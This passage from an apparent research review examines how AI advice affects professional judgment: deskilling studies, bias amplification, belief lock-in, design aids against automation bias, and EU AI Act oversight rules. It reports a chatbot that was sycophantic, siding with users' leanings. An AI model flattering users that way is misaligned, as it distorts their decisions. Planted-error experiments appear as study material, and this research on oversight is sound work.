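Detection rates did not differ significantly between the first and last phases for either inexperienced or experienced doctors. The inexperienced doctors' rate appeared to rise almost entirely because those who already had higher detection rates did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. The result for experienced doctors does not rule out a decline, because its confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

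The inexperienced doctors are the closest evidence on whether juniors, like those in the aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues, would learn to manage without a tool. They found more polyps with the software but kept little or none of the improvement without it. About 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and beginners might have improved in that time anyway. The trial had no group of beginners who never used the software, so it cannot show whether the software held them back. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

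Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may be temporary, because doctors may look less carefully while they still have the software for other patients and recover once it is gone. A Japanese study is a better test of this idea because its doctors used the software throughout. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at a centre where half of the rooms had the software. Detection in the rooms without it did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the rest showed no significant change.

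That finding counts against a general loss of skill, but it comes from one centre, and growing experience could have hidden a small loss. The Japanese group's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) says that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to support a definite conclusion. These studies all concern a visual skill, so they provide little evidence about moral deskilling.

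### A model that exaggerates its teachers' bias

Retraining can do harm even if nobody loses any skill. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image model trained on their 5,000 answers amplified this small bias, choosing "more sad" 65% of the time.

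The researchers then trained the same kind of model on other sets of labels to find out why.

| Labels used for training | Labels that were "more sad" | Model's answers that were "more sad" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 51% |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 53% | 53% |
| Participants' answers | 53% | 65% |
| Random answers with a slight lean to "more sad" | 53% | 100% |

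When the labels are random, the faces don't help predict them, so the model makes the fewest mistakes by always choosing the more common label. Participants' answers were right only 63% of the time, so the model had some real pattern to learn but also relied on which answer was more common. Similarly, if seven experts would treat a patient and three would not, software that shows only "treat" reports just the more common answer.

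The model was 66% accurate, slightly better than the people who trained it. Goldberg's formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated because they removed random variation, and something similar may have happened here. But a hospital that compared only accuracy would have adopted the model without noticing that it had made a shared bias five times as large.

A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces, seeing the model's answer after giving their own. Before they worked with the model, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the model, they chose it in 56.3% of their first answers on average, and in 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the model's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just accepting its advice.

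In a parallel chain that used people instead of a model, the bias did not grow. People who saw the model's answers but believed they came from a person also became more biased, but less so than people who knew the answers came from an AI. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgments. The experiment was short, and the researchers did not retrain the model on the second group's answers, so they observed one cycle of the feedback loop and inferred the "snowball effect" from it.

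### When beliefs lock in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the feedback loop between people and AI continues. In its formal model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number, such as the risk of an operation. In every round, each person makes a new measurement, which has a random error but is right on average. The people do not communicate with one another, but they receive the AI's current estimate, and the AI receives theirs.

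Everyone combines estimates sensibly, giving more weight to those held with more confidence, except for one mistake. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told it earlier. The AI makes the same mistake about them. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. If *m* is the AI's confidence and *u* is each person's, then in the next round

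*u* = the person's own evidence + λ₂ × the AI's previous *m*

*m* = the AI's own evidence + (N − 1) × λ₁ × each person's previous *u*.

The confidence the AI passes on therefore returns to it two rounds later, multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the returned confidence shrinks with each cycle, and new measurements eventually bring everyone's beliefs to the true value. If it is above 1, the returned confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the errors in the earliest measurements dominate and beliefs settle on a false value.

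With N = 101 and both trust values at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly at the boundary, where beliefs still approach the truth but people become overconfident. Adding one more person would raise the product to 1.01, and beliefs would lock onto a false value. If both trust values rose to 0.11, the product would be 1.21, and after 50 round trips an early piece of evidence would have been counted about 14,000 times. If they fell to 0.09, the product would be 0.81, and the echo of that evidence would almost vanish over the same 50 trips.

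The result does not show how far the locked-in value is from the truth. If 100 people's errors are independent, even the average of their first measurements is typically off by only about a tenth of one person's error. The group may therefore settle on a nearly correct answer with far too much confidence. It then loses the ability to correct itself, because someone with a new and decisive measurement can hardly move the estimate. In an information cascade, people stop revealing what they know. Here they keep reporting it, but the repetition of earlier estimates outweighs it.

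Having many users does not guarantee lock-in. If the AI averaged people's views, it would give each of 100 users a weight of 0.01. The product would then equal λ₂, so beliefs would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows, and note that fact-checking and knowledge the AI gains independently of its users would work against lock-in. For a consensus-trained system, it therefore matters most whether its developers treat a thousand decisions made with the tool's help as a thousand independent opinions.

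### A simulated population and a year of chats

The researchers next simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. Each held an opinion taken from an internet debate, for example on whether a falling population would benefit future generations. The same model also played an authority, which read all 100 opinions and announced a combined view. The artificial people consulted the authority and revised their opinions over many rounds.

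On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the debate about the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions started in two opposing camps with an average near 0.5 and ended at around 0.9 after 200 rounds. Averaging the opinions would have left the group near 0.5, so the language model's own leanings may have caused much of the shift. Every participant was the same model, following instructions about how much to trust the authority, and none received new evidence during the debate. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how people would behave.

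Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the ideas in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart two randomly chosen ideas were in the tree, and concentrated on ideas about morality, politics and religion.

The diversity of those ideas fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose significantly among GPT-3.5-turbo users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been learning to use chatbots for a wider range of purposes. When the researchers included ideas on all subjects, diversity fell for both models.

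They also checked whether the trend in diversity changed when the site switched to a new version of a model, since a new version might have learned from more recent users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches, but on another measure diversity appeared to rise after one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, diversity appeared to fall on all six measures after new versions arrived, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

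Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at certain tasks, leading people to use it more for those. The logs also record only what people wrote about, and someone who asks ten questions about abortion in one week produces a narrow set of messages without necessarily changing any opinion.

### Whether advice makes judgments more alike

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured decisions directly by giving 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including forecasting the stock market, choosing investments and dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a general-purpose chatbot, which the researchers had not trained on past answers to these tasks, while others decided without one.

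The chatbot was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to side with the user. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. The gap between people with opposite leanings still shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic had a weaker effect, but it did not push people further apart than having no chatbot.

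On tasks with a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the lost variation had been error. But the gap between the two groups shrank by a similar amount on tasks without a right answer, and people became more confident about those decisions too. Someone who was inclined to keep all the money but gives some away after the chat may have noticed something she had overlooked, or may have given up a preference she was entitled to hold. The average gap between two groups is also an incomplete measure of variety, since it could shrink while people within each group became more different from one another. The experiment measured decisions immediately after a chat, so it cannot show whether people grow more alike over months of use.

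### Telling noise from useful dissent

Less variation is a gain if the variation was noise. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a 2026 randomised trial, found that the software helped junior doctors and suggests that it could narrow differences in performance between doctors.

But variation that harms individual decisions can help a group. Suppose that eleven doctors are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. As in the cascade example, a majority vote among them is right 92% of the time. If they all start following a tool that is right 80% of the time, each doctor improves from 70% to 80%, but the majority vote falls from 92% to 80% because all eleven votes are now the same. The tool would help a hospital where one doctor sees each patient, but it could hurt one that relies on second opinions for difficult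 cases.

A simple way to measure noise is to give people the same case twice, some weeks apart and without advice. Suppose estimates of one patient's risk have a variance of 100 across doctors and 36 when the same doctor repeats the estimate. About a third of the variation is then inconsistency within doctors, and the rest is stable disagreement between them. Stable disagreement is not always useful, since a judge can be consistently too harsh.

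Researchers can test whether disagreement contains information by comparing people's unaided answers with later facts. As with any warranted departure, those facts have to come from outside the consensus. Suppose a tool calls a group of skin lesions harmless, and 2% of them turn out to be cancer when the dermatologist agrees and 20% when she disagrees. Her dissent is valuable because it identifies the patients who need a biopsy, even though she is wrong four times out of five. If the two rates were the same, her dissent would add no information, and losing it would do no harm. The same test could show whether the variation that disappeared from bail decisions in Dane County was worth keeping.

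Researchers have no independent test, like a biopsy, to settle a moral disagreement, but they can check whether someone gives the same answer a month later, applies the same reason to similar cases and keeps the view after hearing the best argument against it. A view that passes these checks is probably not noise, though it may still be mistaken. The checks require answers that people gave before seeing the tool's advice. An institution that keeps only final decisions cannot run them, and developers who retrain the tool on those decisions will count agreement that the tool helped to produce as new evidence that it was right.

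## Experiments on designs that protect or weaken independent judgment

Asking people for an answer before they see the advice gives an institution the data for those checks, and may change what they decide. Designers can also slow people down, explain the advice, show how reliable it is, withhold it, or make it harder to reject. To protect warranted departures, a design has to make people more sceptical of wrong advice than of right advice. If it makes them equally sceptical of both, they will override more advice but will not necessarily make better decisions.

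Most experiments on these design choices used simulated tools or general-purpose chatbots, often with errors the researchers had planted, so they are indirect evidence about consensus-trained systems.

### Answering before the advice appears

People who see a system's advice before answering may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. Answering first gives them something to compare the advice with, and any disagreement shows which cases need a second look. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier research in which people made better decisions when they answered first. In the skin-disease study summarised by MIT, both clinicians and lay people coped worse with wrong advice when they saw it before answering. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a proposal for radiologists to read each breast scan and write down their impression before seeing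 the AI's assessment. Teachers would later use the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed.

Studies that only compare people's answers before and after advice can't show whether answering first makes a difference. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year medical students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Their accuracy rose, but the chatbot might have helped just as much if they had consulted it at the start.

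Answering before seeing the advice takes time, and people may become attached to their answers. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, German dermatologists answered first and mostly kept their answers, whether right or wrong. Nobody saw the advice first, so the order may not be why they kept them.

### Steps that force reflection

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual decision so that people think about the case. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues ran an influential early test of such steps with AI advice.

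The participants were 199 Americans recruited online. For each photographed meal, they were asked to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and pick a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested removing another.

Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one version also showed a confidence percentage when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs gave the same suggestion and explanation, but participants had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to remove.

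| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, people who used it with a forcing step were right about three times as often as people who used it without one, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

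The forcing steps barely changed overall accuracy, probably because they also made people less willing to accept good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people were right about 72% of the time if advice appeared immediately and 67% if there was a forcing step. At those rates, forcing steps would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. That threshold is rough, since the difference in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance. A hospital might accept lower overall accuracy if following wrong advice did much more harm than rejecting right advice.

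Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who trusted the AI more, or said they would like to use it often, tended to do worse when it was wrong. An organisation that chose an interface by asking staff which they liked might therefore pick one that protects them poorly against the AI's errors.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing steps mainly benefit people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They base this on performance on the whole task, which required choosing both an ingredient to remove and its replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. But both groups became much better at choosing the ingredient to remove, improving from 8% to 29% correct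 among people high in the trait and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce how much AI recommendations biased predictions of whether psychiatric patients would be violent. The steps worked especially poorly for people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, cites findings that forcing steps can worsen automation bias and mentions the risk that doctors tire of alerts.

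The meal task may have suited forcing steps unusually well, because the overlooked ingredient was visible in the photograph and anyone who looked again could find it. A psychiatric file may contain no such decisive evidence, so thinking about it for longer may not show whether the AI is wrong.

### Explanations that help people check, or persuade them

An explanation can help people find a mistake. If a tool's stated reason for recommending a drug is that the patient has no allergies, a doctor who knows of an allergy can reject the advice at once. But an explanation can also make advice seem more credible without helping anyone check it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, every suggestion came with an explanation, and people who were shown both right away still followed most of the wrong suggestions.

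*AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem. This may explain some of the conflicting results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats for a language model's explanations and report that setting out the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians find and correct the model's errors in written cases. A physician can check each step of such reasoning against the patient's symptoms and test results. But *Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate a language model's accuracy. In Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment, participants had no facts to check, and they followed moral advice equally often with and without reasons.

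An explanation from a consensus-trained system might make a shared mistake harder to notice. If the system has learned the profession's usual answer, a plausible explanation will probably give the profession's usual reasons, which someone with the same training is likely to accept. A list of the facts the system used, and the important ones it lacked, might be more useful. It would help a doctor notice that a patient's allergy was missing from the system's data, and might have stopped Green and Chen's participants from counting a defendant's previous arrests twice.

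### Accuracy figures and confidence signals

A tool can show how far to trust its advice rather than explain it. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compares five ways of reporting an AI's performance in a controlled study of 272 people. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

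Suppose a tool is right in 90% of all cases but was right in only 11 of the 20 past cases most like the current patient's. A doctor can't use the 90% figure to choose which recommendations to question, because it is the same for every patient, but the tool's record on similar cases is a reason to recheck this one. Participants in the study made better decisions but did not report understanding the AI any better. Wang suggests that people learn when to rely on a tool more from seeing how it performs than from explanations.

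A hospital can produce these local records only if it has enough similar cases and a trustworthy way to grade the system's recommendations. If it grades a consensus-trained system against the same specialists' labels that trained it, the record will look excellent wherever the specialists agree, including where they are all wrong. The doctor would then have the least warning of mistakes that the whole profession shares. Grading past recommendations against biopsies or later events would avoid this problem.

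### The Lahore nudge trial

The Lahore group's earlier trial had shown that planted errors could mislead even doctors with AI training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, the group exposed every doctor to such errors and tested whether displaying an overall accuracy figure together with a warning about each case would help.

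They asked 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 available. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. As before, physicians could choose whether to consult the chatbot, but a randomly chosen group now also saw two cues:

- an accuracy anchor, which reported how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests;
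- a traffic light for each case, with a numerical rating, based on how confident three language models were in the recommendation.

In the registered plan for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the light is red if the three models' average confidence is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A general safety warning stays on the screen even when the light is green.

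Reviewers again scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group an answer came from. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all the improvement came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, it was about 15 points on those cases. The average improvement is about half the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, but this comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and different doctors.

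This is encouraging evidence that a display can help trained professionals deal with bad advice, but it comes from one trial with a wide confidence interval, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The two cues also appeared together, and the trial did not separate their effects. Wang's results suggest that the traffic light produced most of the benefit, since an overall accuracy figure did not help people in that study. The anchor may even have been too reassuring in this trial, because half of the recommendations were flawed by design and any benchmark figure well above 50% overstated their reliability.

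Better scores do not necessarily mean more independent judgment. A physician who sees a red light may go back to the patient's symptoms and reason through the case again. Another may reject the recommendation because the light is red, and so defer to the warning instead of the chatbot. Researchers could distinguish these responses by giving some sound recommendations a red light and some flawed ones a green light. The wrong lights should mislead physicians less often if they check the case themselves.

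### When the checking models share the error

The traffic light depends on the checking models detecting the adviser's errors. The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so the model that supplied the advice also helped to rate it. If that model's usual accuracy were 90% and it rated its confidence in its own recommendation at 100%, the other two models' confidence ratings would have to average less than 85% for the light to turn red.

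Planted errors probably make this arrangement look better than it would in a clinic. Because the researchers inserted the mistakes, all three models may have been rating a recommendation that conflicted with the answer they would have given themselves. GPT-5.1 would make a genuine mistake unprompted, and models trained on similar medical texts might make the same one. If three checkers each missed 20% of errors independently, all three would miss the same error less than 1% of the time, but if they always missed the same errors, the second and third checkers would catch nothing that the first had missed.

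A warning system that catches few errors can also create false security. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a warning light turns red for 80 of the 100 errors and 90 of the 900 sound recommendations. When the light is not red, the advice is wrong in 20 of 830 cases, or about 2%. If the checkers instead share many of the chatbot's blind spots and catch only 30 of the errors, with the same 90 false alarms, the advice is wrong in 70 of 880 cases without a red light, or about 8%. Doctors who learned from the first system to relax when the light is not red would face more than three times the risk they expected with the second.

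The problem is most serious when the error is also the profession's usual view. If most textbooks recommend a treatment that does not work for a certain group of patients, all three models may give it full confidence. A doctor with a good reason to withhold it would see a green light as well as the recommendation, and might treat the ratings as separate evidence even though they all come from the same textbooks. For that doctor, the display could be worse than no display. A check that uses different information, such as a laboratory test or a system trained on patient outcomes, would be a better safeguard. A trial could measure the danger by using cases where the models share a real error and later medical evidence has established the right answer.

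### Showing how past judges split

The most direct way for a consensus-trained system to keep a minority view visible is to report how the experts split. Instead of seeing only "treat", the doctor in the earlier example would see that seven of ten experts had recommended treatment and three had not, preferably with their reasons. The doctor could then check whether the three had noticed something that applies to this patient.

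None of the experiments above with clinicians, judges or admissions officers tested such a display. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of disagreement. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) first collected answers from 34 online workers in a pilot. The researchers then designed an experiment in which decision-makers received an AI's recommendation together with a second opinion from one of these workers, and varied how often the workers agreed with the AI. This design can show how people respond when one person contradicts a tool, but not how they respond to a record of disagreement among the experts whose labels trained it.

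In Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of AI advisers, one dissenting adviser made people more likely to reject the majority's advice, whether it was right or wrong, which is a reason for caution. Giving a doctor the experts' reasons might help more than giving only a count of their opinions, because the doctor can compare the reasons with the facts of the case. A count can also overstate the evidence if the experts copied one another, as in the cascade example.

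To show clinicians how experts split on a case, developers would have to pay several experts to judge it independently and keep their separate answers, which costs more than collecting one label. A useful trial would randomly show clinicians a single answer, the split, or the split with reasons, using cases where a biopsy or follow-up examination had established the correct diagnosis, including some where the minority was right. Researchers could then measure how often clinicians shown each display rejected the majority answer when it was wrong, and how often they rejected it when it was right.

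### Withholding advice

A tool can also withhold advice when it is uncertain. In theory, this lets people use their own information when a recommendation would be least informative. For a consensus-trained system that keeps each expert's answer, these would often be the cases where the experts disagreed.

Buçinca and colleagues' button hid all advice, good or bad, until participants asked for it. Selective withholding instead depends on the tool identifying its own uncertain cases, so their experiment provides little evidence on whether this approach would work.

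Whether withholding a tool's advice in uncertain cases helps depends partly on how well people do alone in those cases. Suppose a tool is right in 55% of the cases it marks as uncertain. Doctors who are right in 65% of those cases on their own would do better without the advice than by following it, while doctors who are right in only 45% would do worse. A hospital needs to measure its doctors' unaided accuracy before choosing a cut-off for withholding advice.

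The display must also show whether the tool is uncertain or found nothing wrong, since people may take a lack of advice as reassurance, as they apparently did in the prescribing experiment. Withholding uncertain advice cannot help with a mistake that a consensus-trained system makes with high confidence because past experts agreed on it.

### Making overrides easy or hard

Every interface makes some answers easier to give than others. A tool may let a doctor accept its advice with one click but require a typed reason or a supervisor's approval to reject it. The best experimental evidence comes from Beck and colleagues' test with company emissions figures, in which extra work discouraged people from rejecting advice, whether or not the advice was right.

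Requiring extra work to override a tool can be useful if most overrides are bad. For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three places that used the Public Safety Assessment. The judges described a tension between its statistics and what they learned about defendants' lives. DeMichele and colleagues suggest that a risk tool can prompt judges to question their hunches. This directs doubt at intuition instead of the tool, and the interviews did not test whether it improves decisions. The idea has some appeal in a place like the city Angelova and colleagues studied, where most judges' overrides were no better than random. But a judge who knows a decisive fact about a defendant must do the same extra work as one who is guessing.

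One remedy is to ask for the same effort whichever answer people choose. In the earlier bail example, an extra cost *k* for departing from a recommendation to jail pushed the threshold for release below a risk of 25%. If accepting the recommendation costs *k* as well, the judge releases a defendant with risk *p* when

3*p* + *k* ≤ (1 − *p*) + *k*.

The two burdens cancel out, and the threshold returns to 25%. Requiring reasons for every decision would take a lot of time, but a court could require them in a random tenth of cases, whether or not the judge followed the tool, and the burdens would still be equal on average. This works only if court leaders treat reasons for following the tool and reasons for departing from it alike. If they question judges only about departures, the extra burden of departing remains.

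*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends that organisations let staff override a tool without hurting their careers by processing fewer cases, and that they train people on cases where the tool is known to be wrong. The first recommendation matters because even a one-click override reduces the income of someone whose pay depends on speed, if checking the case takes ten minutes.

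### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law leaves most of these design choices open. The AI Act's rule on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to high-risk AI systems. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must supply them in a form that lets overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation. Overseers must also be able to keep in mind that they may trust the system too readily, a tendency named in the rule as automation bias.

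These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says that a law adopted in May 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as education and criminal justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, which include many medical devices. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards, which covers how AI providers manage quality.

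Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act requires providers to make awareness possible but does not directly regulate the bias. Awareness may not be enough, since training did not fully protect the doctors in the Lahore group's first trial. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. Automation bias depends partly on motivation and working conditions, which the organisation using the system controls. The Act requires that organisation to appoint competent overseers, but it places the specific duty about automation bias on providers, who can display a warning but cannot stop a manager from penalising staff who act on it.

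The duty will also be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would often need to know what the right decision was, which is sometimes unknown.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether an organisation complies. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that staff have been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. This takes few resources, but an organisation could pass even if its staff approved every recommendation without reading the case. An auditor can instead observe overseers at work and measure whether they notice wrong outputs and correctly override them. Langer and colleagues favour finding a workable combination of the two, because tests of overseers' performance need expertise, may not carry over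 to other workplaces and may have to be repeated after an update.

Even a direct test gives limited certainty. If an auditor plants 20 errors and an overseer catches 16, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Planted errors would also provide little evidence about mistakes that the overseer and a consensus-trained system share, because an auditor who takes the right answers from the same profession may not know that these mistakes exist.

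Article 14 contains one stricter rule. Before anyone acts on a match from certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately verify it. This does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. Legislators can therefore require a check as well as awareness, although two people who both see the system's answer first may make the same mistake.

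The table sets out the likely effect of each design on warranted departures, and how good the evidence is.

| Design choice | Likely effect on warranted departures | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | More, though people may also keep wrong answers | Moderate; few direct comparisons with professionals |
| Forced reflection | More when a second look can reveal the error | Mixed |
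| Explanations | More if easy to check; possibly fewer if merely persuasive | Mixed |
| Overall accuracy figure | Little or none | Weak; one study of 272 people |
| Accuracy on similar past cases | More, if independent evidence settled those cases | Weak to moderate; same study |
| Accuracy anchor with traffic light | More when the checkers catch the error; possibly fewer when they share it | Moderate for planted errors; untested for shared ones |
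| Showing the experts' split | Probably more, along with some unwarranted departures | Weak and indirect |
| Withholding uncertain advice | More if people judge those cases well alone | Mainly theoretical |
| Extra work to override | Fewer, along with fewer unwarranted departures | Moderate; one large experiment outside the professions studied here |
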